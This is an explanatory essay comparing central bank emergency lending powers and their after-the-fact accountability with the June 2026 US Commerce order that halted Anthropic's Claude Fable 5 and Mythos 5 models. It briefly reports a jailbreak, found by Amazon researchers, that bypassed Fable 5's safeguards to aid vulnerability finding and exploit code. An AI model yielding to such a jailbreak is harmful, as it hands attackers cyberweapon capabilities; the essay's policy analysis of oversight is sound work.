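# Central Bank Emergency Powers and After-the-Fact Accountability as a Model for Stopping AI Systems in a Crisis

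## What are central bank emergency powers, and why compare them with a power to stop AI systems?

A central bank issues a country's money and acts as banker to its commercial banks. Most central banks also have emergency powers, which let a few officials decide to lend very large sums within hours in a financial crisis. The central bank answers for the lending later to legislatures, auditors and courts.

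Acting first and accounting for it later might also suit an overseer, meaning a public body with authority over the developers of the most capable AI systems. An overseer might one day have to stop such a system before there is time for a hearing. It would do this through an emergency halt, which is an order, effective at once and without a prior hearing, to stop deploying or training an AI system. Whether central banking offers a usable model for that power depends on how emergency lending works and on how far central banks have actually been held to account afterward.

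### Bank runs and the lender of last resort

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lends most of the money to borrowers who repay it over months or years. Only a small fraction of depositors want their money at any one time, so a small stock of cash is normally enough, but not once depositors expect one another to withdraw. Lewis (2016) explains in *Unto us a lender of last resort is born*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that anyone who fears others will withdraw is best off withdrawing first, so the fear causes the run. The bank must then find cash quickly. If it sells assets in a hurry, their prices fall and the panic spreads to other banks.

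A bank in this position may be illiquid, meaning that its loans are sound and worth more than it owes, but it cannot turn them into cash in time. Or it may be insolvent, meaning that it owes more than everything it owns is worth, which waiting will not fix. A short loan can save an illiquid bank, but a loan to an insolvent one mostly lets some creditors get their money out at the lender's expense. The two are hard to tell apart in a panic because nobody is sure what anything is worth. Lenders therefore ask for collateral, assets such as government bonds that the lender may keep if the borrower does not repay.

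A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to sound borrowers who are short of cash when nobody else will. The London banker Francis Baring seems to have coined the phrase in 1797, the year the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold. Another banker, Henry Thornton, responded to that crisis with the first thorough analysis, *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802). Thornton wanted the Bank to keep up the supply of money in a panic, but not to rescue every bank that had got into trouble through its own rashness.

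Central bankers still quote the version by Walter Bagehot, editor of the *Economist*. *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis* (Schneider, 2021) summarises it as a rule that the central bank should lend freely to solvent institutions, against security that would count as safe in ordinary times, and at a higher interest rate than the market's. Later commentators, not Bagehot, numbered these as three principles. Lending freely removes the reason to run. Good collateral partly substitutes for a solvency test that nobody has time to carry out properly. People still argue about the purpose of the high rate. Today it is usually read as a punishment for imprudent borrowers, but Lewis notes that Bagehot wrote of a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", which may mean a cost for lenders who hoard cash. Lewis also notes that Bagehot worried about money leaving the country.

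Bagehot wanted the Bank to commit in advance to helping in a crisis, since a promise of help calms depositors only if they believe it. The Bank had stated that everyone with proper security received help in the crisis of 1866, and in *Lombard Street* (Bagehot, 1873) he read this as admitting a duty. The Bank did not readily agree. Schneider finds that its governors deliberately stayed vague about whether they had such a duty, partly to discourage reckless borrowing and partly to keep their own discretion.

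### Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act

The United States gave its central bank, the Federal Reserve, a lender-of-last-resort role from its founding in 1913, but chiefly towards banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, permits lending beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The wording before 2010 was short, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 guide for members of Congress, goes through it clause by clause:

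- At least five of the seven governors had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", a phrase with no specific legal definition.
- The Federal Reserve could then "discount", which in practice means lend, for "any individual, partnership, or corporation".
- The borrower had to offer security "to the satisfaction of" the regional reserve bank making the loan.
- The interest rate had to respect the same limits as ordinary loans to banks.
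- The reserve bank had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.

The provision set no limit on the amount lent, had no expiry date and did not require consent from anyone outside the Federal Reserve. Between 1932 and 1936 the Federal Reserve made only 123 loans under it, worth a total of $1.5 million. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* (2021) describes the borrowers as mostly small businesses in places where bank loans were not available. The Federal Reserve then made no loans to firms other than banks under the provision until 2008, when it used it on a far larger scale.

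### The letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866

Central banks were acting first and answering later before the Federal Reserve existed. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 allowed the Bank of England, then still privately owned, to issue £14 million of banknotes against securities, and required gold behind every new note beyond that. The Act also split the Bank into an Issue Department, which held the gold, and a Banking Department, which lent out of its own reserve of notes. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, point out that in a panic the Banking Department could run out of notes while the Issue Department still had enough gold to back the whole issue. This nearly happened in 1857. On 11 November the Bank held about £7.2 million in bullion, and its Banking Department had £957,000 of notes left, according to figures the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister,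 gave to Parliament (Hansard, the official record of debates, *HC Deb 04 December 1857 vol 148 cc145-226*).

The Act had no emergency clause. According to notes on The Peel Web, a history site, someone suggested during drafting that three ministers might sanction an issue above the limit. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister behind the Act, preferred to rely on people having the courage to act. The Bank's governor of the time said Peel expected that in a crisis "men will be found willing to assume such a responsibility".

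Ministers assumed it in three crises. Each time, they wrote to the Bank that it could keep lending even if this took it over the limit. They promised that, if it did go over, they would ask Parliament for an indemnity, an Act that protects people from the legal consequences of something they have already done. The letters did not change the law. William Gladstone, Chancellor in 1866, said in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 June 1866 vol 184 cc467-9* that the government had no power to lift the limit and could give only an "engagement" to apply to Parliament. If the Bank's directors broke the Act, they were relying on ministers who could not guarantee that Parliament would protect them.

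In October 1847 the decision came late. A critic recalled in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill* that the Chancellor had told a deputation of Liverpool merchants on the 20th that no relaxation was called for, and had signed the letter on the 25th. The letter worked almost at once. Demand for notes fell once people knew they could get them, and the Bank never crossed the limit. No indemnity was therefore necessary, but the government still summoned Parliament early. The Commons appointed a committee of inquiry, and in February 1848 approved the ministers' conduct without a division. Peel, by then out of office, defended the letter and stressed that ministers had gone to Parliament "forthwith".

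The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857. After the letter of 12 November, it moved £2 million of notes, in two steps, from the Issue Department to the Banking Department without gold to back them. Most of these notes stayed in the Bank; the excess in public hands peaked at £928,000 on 20 November and was gone by 1 December. The Chancellor brought in an indemnity bill on 4 December. He said the House should indemnify the directors and those who advised them if the action was right, but "If it is wrong, let them refuse that indemnity."

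Parliament took only a week to pass the bill, on 11 December, with support from the opposition (Neumann 2016, *The Nightmare before Christmas*). One member objected that the House was acting on "very slender evidence", the Chancellor's own speech and some correspondence (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 December 1857 vol 148 cc274-313*). The Chancellor had conceded that it might have been more convenient to judge the crisis once it was over. It was still going on, and his bill also let the Bank keep exceeding the limit until 28 days after Parliament returned from its recess. Parliament made a real decision, and the directors would have faced consequences had it rejected the bill, but it did not conduct an investigation. The wider inquiry went to a select committee.

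The third letter followed the collapse of Overend, Gurney & Company, a very large dealer in commercial debts. On 9 May 1866 the firm sought £400,000 from the Bank. Three bankers, one of them a former governor of the Bank, inspected its books and judged the business "rotten beyond redemption". The Bank refused, and the firm closed on the afternoon of 10 May. Bagehot's rule requires refusing an insolvent borrower, and Schneider thinks insolvency was the main reason for the refusal. She also notes that Overend was the Bank's leading commercial rival, that it had tried to frighten the Bank in 1860 by withdrawing a large sum at once, and that no record of the inspection survives in the Bank's archive.

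Panic followed the next day. Gladstone told the Commons on 11 May that he had received no formal report until about two and a half hours earlier, and that what he had heard since was "general and partially indefinite" (Hansard, *House Of Commons*). He announced the letter that night. Accounts differ on who wanted it. Lewis says the Bank's governors asked for relief, but the correspondence Schneider quotes, which is closer to the event, shows them telling Gladstone that their reserve was probably sufficient, while London's bankers crowded his office to demand that he act.

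The panic subsided, and the Bank again stayed within the limit, this time by borrowing notes from London banks each evening and returning them the next morning. One bank alone lent it between £80,000 and £200,000 a night from 15 May to 6 June. The letter required a minimum interest rate of 10 per cent and assigned the profits of the extra lending to the public. This gave the Bank a motive not to use the letter, because it could then keep what it earned. Its profits for the half-year to August 1866 were 37.7 per cent higher than a year before. Huang and Thomas find no evidence that the Bank handed over its profits after any of the three crises.

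The minimum rate may also have led the Bank to keep its rate high for longer. Gladstone's promise covered only advances made while the Bank charged at least 10 per cent, and in June a member of Parliament reported a rumour that the directors were keeping the rate up for fear of losing its protection. The rate stayed at 10 per cent for 95 days, far longer than the peak rate had lasted in 1847. Sir Edward Watkin, a railway magnate and member of Parliament, called three times for a Royal Commission into the crisis and the Bank's conduct. Neither party wanted to reopen the argument over the 1844 Act, and no inquiry took place.

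The Bank of England's lending in the three crises holds up fairly well. Anson, Bholat and colleagues examined the Bank's daily ledgers in *The Bank of England as lender of last resort* and found that its conduct broadly fitted Bagehot's rule, with some variation between crises. The Bank was held to account less consistently. In 1857 a clear breach of the statute meant the government needed Parliament's agreement. When there was no breach, as in 1866, scrutiny depended on whether politicians wanted it, and that year they did not.

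### Controls before and after use, and two kinds of halt

Legislators can restrain an emergency power both before and after its use. Controls set beforehand fix the trigger (what must be true before anyone may act), consent (who must agree), scope (whom and what the power covers) and an expiry date, on which an order or lending scheme ends unless someone renews it. The old Section 13(3) had a trigger, a consent rule (the vote of five governors) and a very wide scope. Gladstone's 10 per cent condition acted partly as an expiry date, since the promise lapsed once the Bank cut its rate.

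Controls that apply after an emergency power is used are disclosure of what officials did, audits of how they did it, lawsuits, and compensation for people wrongly harmed. In after-the-fact review, a legislature, auditor, court or inquiry examines an emergency act once it has taken effect. The indemnity bill of 1857 is an early example. A control before use can prevent a bad decision, but it may take hours that officials do not have. Controls after use avoid that delay, but the money has gone or the firm has closed before anyone looks.

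An emergency halt of an AI system can take two forms. A deployment halt is an order to stop offering or running a finished model, and it affects both the company that made the model and everyone who relies on it. A training halt is an order to stop a run that is producing a new model. The developer may lose expensive work, but outsiders may not notice.

Either kind can be compared with emergency lending because officials may need the power within hours, will have to use it on uncertain facts, and can do great harm by misusing it. Gladstone relied on what alarmed bankers told him in one afternoon. An overseer might have only a few early reports of what a model had done, and no agreed explanation. A misjudged loan can waste public money or prop up a firm that ought to fail, and a misjudged halt can cripple a sound company and cut its customers off from a system they depend on. However, emergency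 lending helps the firm that receives it, which has usually asked for the money, while a halt hurts its target, which has good reason to resist.

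## What happened when the US government stopped an AI model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted two models that the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. Commerce acted under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, and kept the restriction in force for 18 days.

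### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

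Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the administration about it that Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The deadline apparently had no legal order behind it, and the models stayed up after it passed. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, some nine hours after the call.

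In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Anthropic explained on 30 June that it had had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

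Formally, Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on dealings with foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by halting deployment. The order did not halt training, although foreign staff could no longer use the models they worked on. It was also poorly suited to the problem, because Americans could use the jailbreak as easily as anyone else. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and left the flaw open to every American user.

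### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice by which Commerce immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. It avoids the delay of the public comment process that new export rules can otherwise go through, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a former State Department legal adviser found nothing new in the instrument but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

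Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 744.22) lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

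Neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns named countries, while the order covered everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including Canadians and Britons. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign spies, but they find no precedent for turning that fear into a worldwide requirement. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the steps that the same section of the 2018 Act prescribes, which include consulting other agencies and giving public notice (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

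Lawyers had a more basic doubt about whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Exporting normally means sending something out of the country. American law also covers "deemed exports", where releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas counts as exporting them to India. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet only types a prompt and gets an answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

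The Commerce Department's past statements support the doubters. Its export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mondaq cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. All three were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House had also passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

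Commerce had two possible replies. It could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. But Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

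Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal authority was at least plausible on its face. The lawyers who had read the letter were more sceptical.

### Two accounts of the facts

Much of the administration's case came from David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein reports that case, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Fortune (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a call that he was making a bad decision. Officials called the export controls a last resort.

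Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter, writing that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He supplied no facts to support this. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. These explanations call for different remedies, because a better filter can block a jailbreak but wouldn't keep out a customer with ties to the Chinese state.

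Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its faults. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

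Unlike the first statement, the later post also said that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Writing such code is closer to an attack than finding a vulnerability is. Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the jailbreak with. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2026), while Anthropic measured how much an attacker would gain over tools already on the market. If Anthropic's tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline removed very little risk, unless the jailbreak would also have unlocked harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such abilities.

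These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. But it had outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Freifeld (2026). The administration has not published the technical evidence outsiders would need to check its claim. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of the flaw better than the administration's, but Anthropic's account of Friday's calls is harder to assess. It does not address Sacks's charge that Amodei refused to act, though the models did stay online until the administration's letter came.

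### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend and negotiated. Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a 26 June letter obtained by the Washington Examiner, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use it (*US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). He also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

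Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were strong, it is harder to see why the model had to go offline while Anthropic improved them.

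Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access began returning the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis of the withdrawal letter by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the specific terms of these commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define what would count as either, so Anthropic could not know beforehand what might prompt a second order.

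### The complaint that one company was singled out

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in February after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Commerce acted in June, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated publicly and said his department had already thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. In *They screwed us* (2026), Axios reported months of personal friction, citing sources on both sides.

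Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A week after the order, President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI was therefore under pressure too, but it received a request before a general release, whereas Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, after its customers had begun to rely on the product.

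The courts have since divided over the Pentagon's measures. In August a federal judge in California found that officials had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington later ruled that national security concerns justified the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case concerned the export order. The rulings make the suspicion of bias in June understandable, but they do not prove bias. Commerce could have dispelled much of the suspicion by stating a standard and showing that it had tested rival models against it.

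### Which controls were present

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing on 14 July. He testified that no other agency had reviewed it and that no rule required such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The table sets out what is known about each of the main controls.

| Control | Present? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | In part | The regulation requires an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Commerce had no public test for when an AI model poses one. |
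| Second consent | No | Lutnick signed alone. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not need their sign-off (S&P Global). |
| Written reasons | In part | Lutnick cited legal provisions and a general risk, but no facts about the models. |
| Expiry date | None reported | House members had to ask what would lead Commerce to rescind the order (Rep. Liccardo's office). |
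| Publication | Not by the government | Anthropic announced the order the same night. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. |
| Appeal | None reported | Anthropic negotiated. The letter lifting the controls contains no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce reimposes them (Spencer Fane). |
| Audit | None known | Neither the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, nor Commerce's inspector general appears to have published a review. |

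Several senior officials, including Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined the Friday calls, but Lutnick did not need their agreement. Even the old Section 13(3), loose as it was, required five Federal Reserve governors to vote for emergency lending. The British ministers of 1847, 1857 and 1866 also acted by letter to the Bank of England, but they promised to go to Parliament if the Bank broke the law. Nobody has reported Lutnick making a similar promise to Congress.

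In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that Commerce had followed no such process.

### The customer's lawsuit and the questions in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a California customer of Anthropic that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The order had immediately cut off some of its developers, who were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost in such a fast-moving field, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the judge to set the order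 aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

Legion voluntarily dropped its suit after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). The suit lasted two weeks at most and ended without a judgment on whether remote access to a model is an export. A short halt can easily end before a court reviews it. The order does its harm in days, and by the time a judge could rule, the government may have withdrawn it and the plaintiff may have little left to gain. Whether Legion could have claimed money for its losses is a separate question of constitutional law.

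Congress does not appear to have opened a formal investigation, but the four House members put twelve questions to Lutnick on 18 June and asked for answers by 26 June. They wanted to know who had carried out the technical evaluation, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first.

In July, members questioned Kessler about some of the same issues at a hearing on the bureau's budget, where the order was one topic among several. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's reported call, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, but he did not describe what CAISI had found before the order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's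 senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

Kessler presented the order as a step toward objective standards for the whole industry (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary arrangement for sharing new models with the government before release. By September relations had improved, and Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had done what the government asked (*Lutnick*, 2026). But in October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still recommending export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

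## What did the Federal Reserve do in 2008, and how did Congress limit it afterwards?

Many of the firms in trouble in the 2008 financial crisis were investment banks, insurers and investment funds, which could not use the Federal Reserve's ordinary loans to banks. In March, the Federal Reserve therefore turned to Section 13(3). By November it had $710 billion outstanding under the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of that money went to whole markets, and the rest went to rescue particular firms.

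### Rescues of single firms

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, depended on short-term debt, and in March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing it. The Federal Reserve made a $12.9 billion bridge loan on 14 March. Two days later a larger bank, JPMorgan Chase, agreed to buy Bear Stearns but did not want some of its mortgage assets. Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to lend but not to buy assets, so it set up a company called Maiden Lane and lent it $28.8 billion to buy the unwanted assets.

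On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG a credit line of up to $85 billion. In return, the government received the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the company. The Federal Reserve later created two more Maiden Lane companies to take over AIG's troubled assets. It also agreed, with the Treasury and the federal deposit insurer, to guarantee assets at Citigroup and Bank of America. The agencies never finalised the Bank of America agreement, and the Federal Reserve paid out nothing under either.

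The old wording was broad enough to allow all of this. Officials judged that the four firms were solvent but might lose access to funding, and they had only days to decide, while the value of almost every asset was falling. AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America later returned to profit, but that does not prove they were solvent when they received help.

### Facilities for whole markets

The Federal Reserve also created six facilities, each a standing offer of emergency loans to a defined class of borrowers on published terms. The amounts below, from the Congressional Research Service, are the most each facility had outstanding at any one time.

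| Facility | Whom it was meant to help | Announced | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Primary dealers | 11 March 2008 | $235.5 billion |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Primary dealers | 16 March 2008 | $146.6 billion |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Money market funds | 19 September 2008 | $152.1 billion |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies that issue commercial paper | 7 October 2008 | $348.2 billion |
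| Money Market Investor Funding Facility | Money market funds | 21 October 2008 | Never used |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) | Buyers of asset-backed securities | 25 November 2008 | $48.2 billion |

Primary dealers are the large securities firms with which the Federal Reserve trades government bonds. The first facility lent them government bonds for 28 days against securities that were harder to sell, and the second lent them cash overnight.

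Commercial paper is short-term debt that large companies issue to meet everyday costs and typically repay within about a month. Money market funds buy much of it with the savings of people who consider the funds as safe as a bank account. On 16 September one such fund admitted that losses on Lehman's debt had pushed its shares below their fixed value of a dollar, and investors tried to pull an estimated $250 billion out of similar funds. The funds could no longer buy commercial paper. The Federal Reserve first lent to banks so that they would buy paper from the funds, and then set up a company to buy it directly from the issuers.

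Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from a bundle of car loans, student loans or credit card debts. TALF lent investors money to buy them. If the bonds lost value, an investor could hand them over and owe nothing more, and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would bear any loss beyond a safety margin.

Borrowers repaid all of the Federal Reserve's Section 13(3) loans with interest, and the Federal Reserve made a profit of more than $30 billion on them, over half of it from AIG. Nobody could have counted on that result in 2008, and some of the loans had fewer safeguards than the Federal Reserve's ordinary lending to banks.

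### The backlash

The loans remained politically controversial despite the profit. The Federal Reserve had rescued firms whose risk-taking had helped cause the crisis. Congress had not voted on any of the loans, and the Federal Reserve named individual borrowers only after legislation and lawsuits forced it to.

These complaints came from left and right and lasted for years. Better Markets (2015), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, said that most of the programmes had "no meaningful transparency, oversight or accountability". *Bipartisan Group Calls for Further Fed Restrictions* (Michel, 2014) quotes fifteen members of Congress from both parties who feared more "massive bailouts to large financial institutions without any congressional action".

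Some critics overstated what had happened. Better Markets put the lending at "tens of trillions of dollars". Totals of that size count every renewal as a new loan, so a firm that borrowed $1 billion overnight for thirty nights appears to have borrowed $30 billion. *The Fed's New Emergency Lending Rules*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the Federal Reserve of lending at below-market rates. The Congressional Research Service rejects that charge for 2008. The rates looked low because the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates generally, but they were still above the market rates they were tied to. The Service does accept that TALF had to offer attractive terms to draw investors in.

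A more serious worry was that firms would now expect rescues and take bigger risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued in a statement from her office (2015) that big institutions that can count on cheap cash in a crisis "have less incentive to manage their risks carefully". The expectation of rescue cannot explain much of the recklessness before 2008, since the Federal Reserve had never used Section 13(3) in this way and few firms could have relied on it, but the worry was more justified afterwards. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, compared abolishing the power to closing the fire department to encourage fire safety, and said he preferred a stricter fire code.

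### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Congress rewrote Section 13(3) in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. Most of the new clauses answered something the Federal Reserve had just done:

- Congress deleted the power to lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation". A borrower now has to be a participant in a facility with "broad-based eligibility", meaning one that serves a class of borrowers and not one named firm.
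- The loans must supply cash to the financial system and must not "aid a failing financial company".
- Insolvent firms may not borrow. The Act treats a firm as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, and it lets the Federal Reserve rely on the firm's own written assurance that it is not.
- A facility may not take assets off the balance sheet of "a single and specific company", as Maiden Lane did for Bear Stearns, or exist to keep one such company out of bankruptcy, as the credit line did for AIG.
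- The Federal Reserve must put a value on all collateral and take enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- Facilities must end "in a timely and orderly fashion".
- The Treasury Secretary must approve each facility beforehand.
- The Federal Reserve must report to committees of both houses within seven days, with regular updates. It must also publish borrowers' names after a delay, and auditors may examine the lending.

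Congress kept the old, undefined trigger and the vote of five governors, and still set no limit on the total amount.

To replace the single-firm rescues it banned, Congress created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the government wind up a large failing financial firm without the disorder of an ordinary bankruptcy. Bernanke thought this made loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG unnecessary and agreed that Congress should remove the power to make them. However, Long points out in *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* that the money initially available under the procedure is capped at 10 per cent of the failing firm's assets.

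Congress later banned the most resented part of the 2008 lending, loans to rescue individual firms, but still allowed the largest part, lending through facilities open to many firms. On 1 October 2008, three of these facilities had a combined $534 billion outstanding. By then the Federal Reserve had committed about $114 billion to Maiden Lane's purchase of Bear Stearns assets and to AIG's credit line.

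### The 2015 rule

The Act required the Federal Reserve to write detailed rules "as soon as is practicable". The Fed published a draft in December 2013 and the final rule on 30 November 2015, more than five years after the Act.

The draft rule largely copied the statute. Critics noted that a ban on rescuing "a single and specific company" might still let the Federal Reserve put two failing companies into one facility and call it broad-based. In the notice that accompanied the final rule, the Federal Reserve (2015) closed this gap by requiring that at least five borrowers be eligible for any facility and that no facility be designed to save specific firms from bankruptcy, however many there are. The second condition matters more, because without it officials could have found five failing firms. The wording leaves unclear whether five borrowers must be eligible on the first day or only at some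 point in the facility's life.

Yellen (2015), who then chaired the Federal Reserve, listed the other main changes in a letter to Senator David Vitter, a Republican critic:

- A firm now counts as insolvent if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts as they fell due during the previous 90 days. The Federal Reserve can also find a firm insolvent on other evidence.
- A borrower that knowingly lies about its solvency must repay at once, and the Federal Reserve will refer it to law enforcement.
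- Loans must carry a penalty rate, defined as one above the market rate in normal circumstances.
- Each facility ends within a year of its first loan unless five governors and the Treasury Secretary agree to renew it. The Federal Reserve must review each one at least every six months.

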